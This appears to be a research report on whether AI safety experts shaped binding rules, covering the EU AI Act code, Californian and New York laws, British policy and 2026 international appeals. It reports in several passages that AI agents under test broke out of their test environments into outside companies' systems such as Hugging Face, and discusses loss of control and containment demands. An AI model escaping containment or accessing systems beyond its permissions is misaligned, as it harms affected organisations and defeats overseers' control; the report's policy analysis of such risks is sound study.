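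The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks from their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, report to the Commission's AI Office by the time they release a model and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test it.

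Companies do not have to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among those that did. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But the duties in the AI Act apply to all of them, and a company that does not sign the code has to show in some other way that it complies.

The Code is the clearest case of AI safety experts supplying the content of a binding rule. Bengio had warned publicly about loss of control before the Commission appointed him, and the Code requires providers of the most advanced models to assess that risk. He still got less than he had asked for at the IDAIS meetings, where he and the other signatories wanted governments to draw red lines. Under the Code, each company instead proposes its own limits, and the AI Office can object to them.

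### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models applied from 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A spokesman said in September that the Commission could also withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

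The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than thirty companies. It also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says the Commission might open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far sent only requests for information.

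Experts also advise the Commission on this work through a scientific panel of sixty members, which the Act provides for. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the panel met on 9 October and includes Bengio. He helped to write the Code and now advises the body that enforces the Act. Haas had this sort of position in mind when he wrote about bureaucratic power, although the Commission makes the decisions.

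It is unclear whether the Act covers what happens before a model goes on sale. It generally exempts research and testing at that stage, and Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that specialists therefore think it does not cover the summer's incidents. A Commission official argues that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. This matters to safety experts because many of the dangers they describe could arise during training or inside a company, before a model is sold. If the courts reject the Commission's reading, the EU's rules will mostly miss those dangers.

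### California's vetoed bill and its successor

In California, AI safety experts first tried to shape the law from outside government. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other "critical harms", keep the ability to shut a model down, and pay for an outside audit every year.

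Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies backed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did eminent researchers including Yann LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who thought it would harm universities and open models. The legislature weakened the bill in August by dropping a proposed new regulator and limiting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and then passed it.

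Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This was a reasonable objection to the threshold, but AI companies' opposition had given him other reasons to refuse. The experts had also disagreed in public, and Haas expected politicians to choose on political grounds when experts disagree.

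Newsom then asked Li to lead a working group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes, a Berkeley computer scientist. Cuéllar had signed the IDAIS statement in Venice that month. Bommasani was a lead writer of the group's report, which came out in June 2025. The group took no position on any particular bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check their claims, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

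Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The EU's rules may not cover such models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

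SB 53 is a better case for epistemic community theory than SB 1047. The governor commissioned experts, and within four months of their report he had signed a law containing most of what they recommended. But the working group included a leading opponent of SB 1047 and had to find measures that she and the bill's sympathisers could both accept. Legislators also left out the recommendation that would have cost companies most, a requirement for outside audits. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, so the outcome does not show whether the experts could have won against a united industry.

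### New York's RAISE Act

New York went through a similar process in a single year. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Hinton and Bengio had championed. That version would have barred a company from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language closer to California's. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

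| Measure | Main duty for severe risks | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Enforcer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks | "Without undue delay" | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, keep a means of shutdown, hire an outside auditor | 72 hours | Attorney general | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat violations |
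| SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Publish a safety plan and follow it | 72 hours | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |

The fines in the two American laws are small for companies with revenues in the billions. The laws may matter mainly because they let the state sue a company for breaking its own published promises, which was harder when the promises were voluntary. Even this effect is uncertain, because in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

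### Proof of safety and disclosure

Many researchers wanted much stricter rules than any of these. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals for international agreements and found that most would start regulating at lower levels of computing power than the EU does. Miotti and Wasil suggested starting at 10^21 operations. Several proposals would allow only an international laboratory to build models above a second threshold, and Bilge's would ban building any model above 2.5 × 10^25 operations. Test results would often decide whether a company could continue.

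Experts disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety" before proceeding, as the IDAIS signatories did in Venice. Righetti assumes that governments will need evidence of danger before intervening. He argues that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may not be dangerous, since a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. He would rather work backwards from results that would persuade a minister, such as those of a controlled trial of whether novices could make one with a model's help.

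Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify that a system is safe, so a law requiring certification would either stop every advanced model or rely on a certificate that meant little. Disclosure was the easiest duty for a divided profession to support, because Li and Bengio could disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is and still both want companies to publish their safety plans. Disclosure could also help produce the missing evidence about safety, if officials study the incident reports and publish what they learn. But companies still decide what risk is acceptable, and the most worried experts wanted to take that decision away from them.

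### The Council of Europe's convention

The only international treaty on AI that is meant to be legally binding came from a different group of experts, diplomats and lawyers who had worked on the subject for about five years. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed on the first day.

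States that join the convention must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies when AI use violates people's rights, require risk assessments, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not mention computing thresholds, loss of control or extinction.

The treaty also has large exemptions. National defence is outside its scope, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use. Governments must follow its principles themselves but may choose other measures for private companies, because the United States and some other negotiators wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies. This exemption matters most, since private companies develop most frontier models.

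The convention comes into force only after five ratifications, at least three by members of the Council of Europe, and it was not in force at the end of 2025. Even once in force, it would have no court or inspectors of its own. A conference of the member states would review their reports, and people would have to rely on national law to enforce its duties. Scholefield and colleagues list it among the initiatives that many researchers consider insufficient because so many rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

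The human-rights lawyers had an institutional advantage over the AI safety experts. The Council of Europe already had the mandate and staff to write treaties about rights, and did so regularly, so a treaty about AI and rights fitted its existing work. Cross's scope conditions for expert influence include a remedy that suits the norms of existing institutions. No international organisation had a comparable mandate for loss of control over AI, so safety experts had to ask governments to create one.

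### Britain

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The party won the election that July, and its government repeated the idea in general terms in the King's Speech but had not introduced a frontier AI bill by December 2026.

The UK government has kept investing in expertise. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October, Narayan (2026) said that the AI Security Institute had more than a hundred technical specialists and was testing the newest models. He also described weeks of talks with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before their release. A regulator with legal powers would not have had to negotiate for access. The autumn Budget gave the institute another £120 million, according to *Budget Bytes* by techUK, a trade body for technology companies. TechUK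 had asked for the increase, which suggests that the industry does not find the institute burdensome.

On the same day, Narayan said the government was "considering" how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health and energy. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI incidents, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

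Commentators disagree about how far the new clause reaches. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests of their models and punish those that refuse, if an energy company or data centre relied on the model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks it does too little, because it lets the government gather information only after an agent has caused an incident through "loss of oversight or control", while sharing information about near misses stays voluntary. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so he gains from stricter rules, but the minister's response to an MP supports him. When she asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith may be right about how far the wording could stretch, but how much of that power is used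 will depend on the secondary legislation.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises the institute's expertise but notes that it "is not a regulator" and that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI. Nothing obliges companies to give the institute access, report incidents or act when its assessment differs from theirs. The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session and a separate regulator that could pause risky training or prohibit a release, as summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using evidence from the institute.

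On 29 November the institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warning that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. The next day Burnham told MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He promised a new Cabinet committee and a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

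The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times as saying that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July. The institute's staff changed the prime minister's agenda within days, which few expert groups can do, although a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had alarmed him as well as the letter. He asked companies to be transparent and promised to pass the Cyber Bill, which was still before Parliament. But he announced no law for frontier AI, and AI developers were still under no legal duty.

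### Do states with experts in office act sooner?

Haas's theory predicts that states in which members of an epistemic community hold official posts will act sooner and go further. In these cases, the prediction mostly fails. British experts held official posts from 2023, but three years later Britain had no frontier AI law. The EU proposed its AI Act more than three years before it appointed the Code's chairs, so their posts resulted from the decision to legislate. In China, Xue Lan and other concerned scientists had advised the government for years, but Singer and colleagues found no binding rules on the risks that most worried those scientists.

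California fits the prediction better than New York because its governor appointed experts before he signed a law. New York had no comparable panel, but its legislature passed a stricter bill in the same month that the Californian group published its report. Campaigners and sympathetic legislators seem to have been enough to get a bill passed, although neither state enacted its strictest version.

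Counting the posts that experts hold may be the wrong way to measure their influence. The British experts test models and brief ministers, while the Code's chairs were writing a document that would define compliance with a law already in force. The Californian group was advising a governor who had just vetoed one bill and expected another. In the EU and California, elected politicians had decided to legislate or were under pressure to, and the experts helped to shape the content. Before October 2026, AI safety experts in Britain had no such bill to work on.

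This narrower claim fits all the cases, but it is easier to defend after the fact than the original prediction, and the cases differ in too many other ways to confirm it. The EU regulates products across a large market and has few leading AI companies to protect. Britain depends on models that American and Chinese companies control, and Smith fears that rules would delay access to them. Either difference could explain the result even if experts had no influence. The Cyber Bill offers a fairer test, because the institute's staff could now advise on the secondary legislation that will set what the clause on AI agents requires.

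## Did the AI incidents of 2026 give expert warnings more force?

Haas expected governments to seek outside advice after a crisis, as they are often said to have done when scientists found the ozone hole. The AI incidents of 2026 offer a chance to test this. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. Other models under test also got into outside systems.

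If the theory is right, governments should have consulted experts more after July and moved towards what the experts wanted. Experts made three joint appeals between July and October, and governments produced an accord, a dialogue and a declaration over roughly the same period.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order behind voluntary reviews of frontier models |
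| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel |
| 28 September | Hinton, Bengio and others publish a paper on the "intelligence explosion" |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord |
| 13 October | About 400 scientists ask for an international body |
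| 9 November | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris Call |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |

### US policy before the breach

The US government had rejected global rules for AI well before July. At the Delhi summit in February, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House science and technology office, spoke about rejecting global governance in favour of national "AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). A White House fact sheet from June, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits Trump with eliminating "overreaching and harmful" Biden-era policies and acting against differing state laws.

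But officials were already holding back individual models. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and how OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its own after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Nolan found few rules and little transparency in either case. On 9 September, a coalition of policy groups was still asking Trump to publish the framework his government used to review frontier models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

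Before the breach, Washington had already started to control frontier models for security reasons, case by case and largely in private, while refusing to discuss international rules. Any effect of the breach or the experts has to be a change from that position.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted only the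 option to pause.

Dario Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Based on LinkedIn profiles, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces these counts and the text of the letter. Many employees of these companies don't do research, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the researchers think.

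Like the 2023 extinction-risk statement, the 2026 letter gave up precision to gain signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of tests today or machines that replace humanity later. thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was worth accepting for so many signatures. The letter still improved on the 2023 statement in that its signatories asked a particular government for a particular piece of work.

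The breach probably brought the letter more attention and some signatures, but is unlikely to have caused it. The letter does not mention Hugging Face, and Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked tools for pacing AI development. More than a thousand people at rival companies would also have struggled to agree on a text within a week.

### A paper on the intelligence explosion

More than twenty researchers went further on 28 September. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz among them, all writing in a personal capacity. They argued that AI systems able to do AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. Society might then fail to adapt, people might lose control of AI systems, and checks on power might weaken. They wrote that, in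 the worst case, a loss of control could lead to human extinction, and they urged governments to prepare before such rapid progress began.

Haas's theory requires experts to explain how a problem arises, and this paper comes closer to doing so than the 2023 statement. It could also cite evidence from inside the companies. Anthropic had reported that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits to over 80 per cent between January 2025 and May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August.

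These figures come from Anthropic, which employs one of the paper's authors, and they measure how much work AI does, not how much faster research goes. The paper uses the word "tentative" for the extrapolations that put the automation of months-long research projects in mid-2028. It also takes a side on a question that had divided researchers in earlier surveys. Its author list shows that several leading figures in the field now share the concern, but not that the rest of the field does.

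### The October letter

On 13 October around 400 scientists from 34 countries, again including Hinton and Bengio, made the most specific appeal. They proposed an international body that would set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, eventually making it public. They wanted developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) reports that they considered voluntary industry commitments insufficient and wanted organisations to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments worked on more formal oversight.

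Yann LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures and do not point to an existential risk. He disagrees with the signatories more about what the incidents show than about how to respond, since better containment is a sensible response to bad engineering too. But someone who accepts his view has less reason to create an international body, because each company could fix its own test environments.

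The incidents clearly affected what the experts asked for. In July they asked for tools that did not yet exist, to control a process that had not yet begun. By October the scientists could ask for isolated test systems and a list of incidents, which engineers know how to provide. This request was more practical but also narrower, because it dealt with AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and not with how fast companies should develop AI.

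### The White House accord

The US government's main domestic response was a voluntary agreement on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). CNA notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

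The companies' most interesting promise is to use external auditors. California's legislators left outside audits out of SB 53, and a year later the largest companies agreed to audits that nobody could enforce. This suggests that the companies objected less to being audited than to being punished for what an auditor might find, although they may also prefer auditors they choose themselves.

The employees' letter and the accord had little in common apart from a general concern with safety. The September paper came out the day before the signing, too late to have shaped the text. If experts supplied any of the accord's content, they did so earlier, probably through the companies that employed them.

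### The US–China dialogue

The first diplomatic result came a few days before the accord, when Trump and Xi agreed after a three-day summit in Washington to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for alerting each other's governments to serious incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that neither side had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to disclose.

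Economic officials did much of the work on the channel. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, concentrated on it in the talks before the summit, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI discussions within trade consultations. The scientists in the Track 2 dialogues had wanted this kind of official contact, but there is no public sign that they were involved.

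Bessent later described a wider purpose. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgement in command, both of which AI safety experts have asked for. But Bessent also stressed that the two countries' interests would sometimes differ, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

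The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi called for coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry's account does not describe any specific agreed safety mechanism.

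Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But this account comes from one official, and Xinhua reported Xi's remarks in more general terms.

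Trump used the same trip to reject international rules. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he told the other APEC leaders, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but added that its bad elements needed careful management. In Delhi in February, his officials had also opposed global governance of AI. After the breach and three expert appeals, the US government was willing to talk to China about incidents, but its position on binding international rules had not changed.

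The next opportunity for a change is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December. WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026) confirms that China and Britain will attend, and Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet there. A new rule is unlikely. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the American hosts have cut sixteen working groups to four tracks and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technological innovation. In July, sources told Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, that the summit was little more than a setting for the two presidents to meet.

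### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is the closest of the three government measures to what the experts wanted. French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the discussions on 9 November, with about fifty leaders, executives and researchers attending in Paris or by video. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text and lists the signatories, which are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face.

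The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models for misuse and for risks from growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to be able to shut their models down, even during training and internal use, when the EU's AI Act may not apply. Policymakers promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

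Many of these promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. The signatories promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but that means little where no authority has set any. Britain signed without a law that would let an authority impose such standards on frontier AI developers.

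Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak and that it set no shared limits on risk. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The Élysée published the text as a press release, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and it creates no duty that a court or regulator could enforce.

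### Requests and results

| What experts asked for | Closest government measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International tools to slow AI development if needed (July) | Planned US–China exchange on testing models | Not granted |
| Preparation for AI that automates AI research (September) | Paris pledge to evaluate risks from growing autonomy | Barely addressed |
| An international body to set containment standards (October) | Paris pledge to build a common evaluation framework, without a new body | Not granted |
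| A registry of serious incidents, eventually public (October) | US–China incident channel; Paris pledge to share information | Partly granted, but not in public |
| Isolation of frontier models from outside networks (October) | Paris pledge to maintain a means of shutdown | Not granted |
| Independent oversight (October) | External auditors in the White House accord; independent evaluators in the Paris Call | Promised without enforcement |
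| More than voluntary commitments (October) | None | Not granted |

Governments did most on incident reporting, where a warning system demands little of them and every government has a reason to want one. The Paris signatories committed to sharing information about incidents and to early-warning systems, and left open only whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Governments did least on the pace of AI development, where limits would restrict companies they hope will win. On the five levels of influence, the autumn produced agreed text and possibly the beginning of an institution, if the US–China channel acquires staff and procedures, but no binding rule.

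Not everything in the middle column can be attributed to the experts. Finland and Norway, which both signed the Paris Call, had led a declaration in September, three weeks before the scientists' letter, that called for exploring an international institution for AI. Diplomatic texts had also used the language of control since Bletchley. The Paris text cites the Security Council's meeting of 23 September, at which Bengio spoke, but none of the three expert appeals.

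### Incidents, company heads and experts

The incidents explain the US–China channel better than any expert appeal does. When another country's AI agents enter its networks, a government has reason to want a telephone call, whether or not it accepts a theory of intelligence explosions. If expert argument had been the stronger influence, the tools for pacing should have done at least as well as the channel, because the employees asked for them two months before the summit and the September paper supplied a reason for them. But the request for those tools, which depended most on expert argument, got nowhere.

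Experts were also in a weaker position after the breach than after the discovery of the ozone hole, which only scientists could detect and link to spray cans. Hugging Face detected and contained the breach without outside help, days before OpenAI connected it to OpenAI's own tests. Hugging Face also reported it to law enforcement. Officials could therefore treat it as a computer crime or a security lapse, which governments already have agencies to handle. They needed experts only to judge whether it was also an early sign of losing control of AI, and LeCun and the UN's scientific panel gave different answers.

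The heads of AI companies are harder to separate from the experts. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the breach the first security incident he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said the world might have to pace AI development while society prepared for new capabilities. Because the agents belonged to his company, Altman did not need an open letter to reach this view. Amodei signed the July letter, and both his company and OpenAI endorsed it, so Washington received the same request from staff and management at once.

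About 200 people at Google DeepMind and a substantial number at Meta signed the July letter, but thezvi mentions endorsements only from OpenAI and Anthropic. All four companies had signed the White House accord, but only OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call in November. This suggests that management's position mattered more than the staff's expertise, though four companies is a very small sample, and Google and Meta may have had unrelated reasons for not signing the Paris Call.

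The October letter is the clearest test, because its signatories asked for isolation and outside control that would slow companies down. It has not succeeded so far. Four days before it appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. A month after the letter, the Paris signatories adopted some of its themes but not its main demands. The letter could still succeed, since eight weeks is a short time for an international body to emerge, and the Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the ozone hole.

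Some evidence suggests that governments wanted more advice. Macron invited researchers to his meeting, and in Britain a letter from the AI Security Institute helped put AI on the prime minister's agenda in late November. The American record is mixed. Until 11 October the Trump administration was blocking American companies from giving the institute, one of the most experienced groups of government testers, early access to their models. Lifting the block was a gain for the experts, but we would not expect a government that turned to experts after a shock to obstruct them first.

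Congress did not turn to experts for a law either. According to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, many senior Democrats privately preferred to hold back legislative text on frontier AI until the next Congress, when they expected to control the House. Because they were waiting for a majority, a clearer scientific case would probably not have made them act sooner.

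## Why did AI experts gain access but few binding rules?

AI safety experts have advised prime ministers, written assessments for about thirty governments and helped draft the European Union's code of practice. The binding rules that followed mostly require companies to test their models, publish safety plans and report incidents. No government has limited how capable a model may become or how fast a company may develop one.

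The experts may have failed to agree on a remedy, or rivalry between the United States and China may have outweighed their advice. AI companies may have blocked whatever would have cost them money. AI may also be harder to regulate than CFCs were, or it may be too early to expect a treaty. Several of these explanations could be true at once, so the most useful evidence is evidence that only one of them predicts.

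### A warning without an agreed remedy

Haas's theory applies to experts who share a policy goal, and AI safety experts share a goal only for research policy. On this explanation, governments heard the experts' warning but no agreed proposal, so they carried on with their own plans. This outcome would not refute the theory, because the experts never met its conditions.

If this is right, governments should act most where experts agree most, and so far they have. Experts agree that governments need more research and better tests, and several governments have founded institutes to work on both. Experts disagree about slowing AI development, and no government has slowed it. But research is cheap compared with slowing development, so a government that ignored the experts and considered only cost would have made the same choices.

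Experts' proposals for a treaty differ widely. Those that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating models at anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 training operations, a ten-thousandfold range. A wide range does not rule out agreement. In the ozone talks, American negotiators first sought a 95 per cent cut and European negotiators a freeze, and they settled in between. But they were all measuring the same chemicals, whereas AI researchers also disagree about what to measure. The campaign group PauseAI would add a model's expected abilities and its number of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler prefer training operations, which regulators can monitor more easily. Other researchers object that the link between computing power and ability is only an observed pattern, which limits how well computing power can indicate danger.

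Any threshold would also become outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want states to meet every year to revise it, while Heim and Koessler suggest doing so every couple of months. Governments could let a technical body revise the threshold, as the EU did with its AI Office, but they would then be agreeing to a limit without knowing how it would change.

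Disagreement cannot be the whole explanation, though. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 even though ozone scientists had not fully agreed. Governments have also failed to act on quite specific AI proposals, such as the October 2026 request for an international body to set containment standards.

Governments also seem to have different priorities from other groups. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Haas thought experts could change such priorities, but a more unified consensus would not change them automatically.

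### Rivalry between the United States and China

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Daniel Kalish (2025) tests epistemic community theory on almost the same subject as this report, comparing the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He concludes that the AI safety movement had many attributes of an epistemic community, but that great-power competition limited its impact. The Biden administration was receptive at first, but political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a return to strategic thinking then took over. China's government supported AI ethics principles and gave experts institutional roles, but put ideological conformity and national security first.

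Some of these causes have little to do with rivalry. A divided Congress or a government that insists on ideological conformity would frustrate experts even without a foreign competitor. Kalish's conclusion that states sidelined the experts also fits Washington better than Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Chinese experts' presence at Bletchley and among the signatories of the extinction-risk statement made AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth. The period Kalish studied ends before California's law and the European code.

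The rivalry explanation makes two distinctive predictions. The two leading states should refuse rules that would slow them relative to each other but cooperate against dangers from third parties, and states outside the race should find it easier to regulate. The failure of every proposal to slow development and the US–China incident channel fit the first prediction. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States produced forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three, a rough measure of who is in the race. Europe passed the most demanding law, as the second prediction implies. But Britain also has little of the frontier industry and has passed no such law, while California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, has one.

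More troublingly, the experts' own warnings may intensify the AI race. A leader who learns that AI could be as consequential as nuclear weapons may decide to slow down, or to develop it before a rival country does. According to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, stories about existential risk have amplified American anxiety about what would happen if China won. Chatham House similarly describes superintelligence as both a desirable prize and an existential risk for whoever loses the race, and notes that opponents of a slowdown often cite this competition.

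In his theory of epistemic communities, Haas expected governments that accepted the same account of a problem to want compatible policies. But Washington and Beijing could both believe that advanced AI will be enormously powerful and therefore each want to build it first. The experts' warning would lead them to cooperate only if they also believed that whoever built it first might lose control of it.

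Rivals can still reach agreements, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows. Comparing AI competition to an arms race may also mislead. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing*, a University of Chicago thesis (2026), argues that AI differs from earlier strategic technologies because it is a general-purpose technology that depends on private companies. Its civilian uses make it harder to freeze than missiles, but they also give both countries reasons to want reliable systems.

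### When great powers agree

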